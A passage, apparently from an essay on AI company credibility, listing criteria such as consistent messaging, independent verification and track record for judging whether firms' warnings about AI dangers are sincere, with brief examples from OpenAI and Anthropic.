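3. Consistency: Does the firm describe the danger in the same way to investors, customers, legislators and its own staff? Lawyers can explain some differences in wording, but they cannot easily explain a danger that grows in front of legislators and shrinks in front of shareholders.
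4. Outside verification: Have people who do not depend on the firm for money or access tested its claim? Anthropic has begun to let evaluators work inside the company, and they will be more useful if they may publish findings that it dislikes. Good answers to the other questions can make a firm's sincerity more likely, but independent tests are the best way to find out whether it is right.
5. Track record: Did the firm's earlier warnings prove accurate, and did it keep its earlier promises? OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, while Anthropic was mostly right about Mythos but withdrew its promise to pause.
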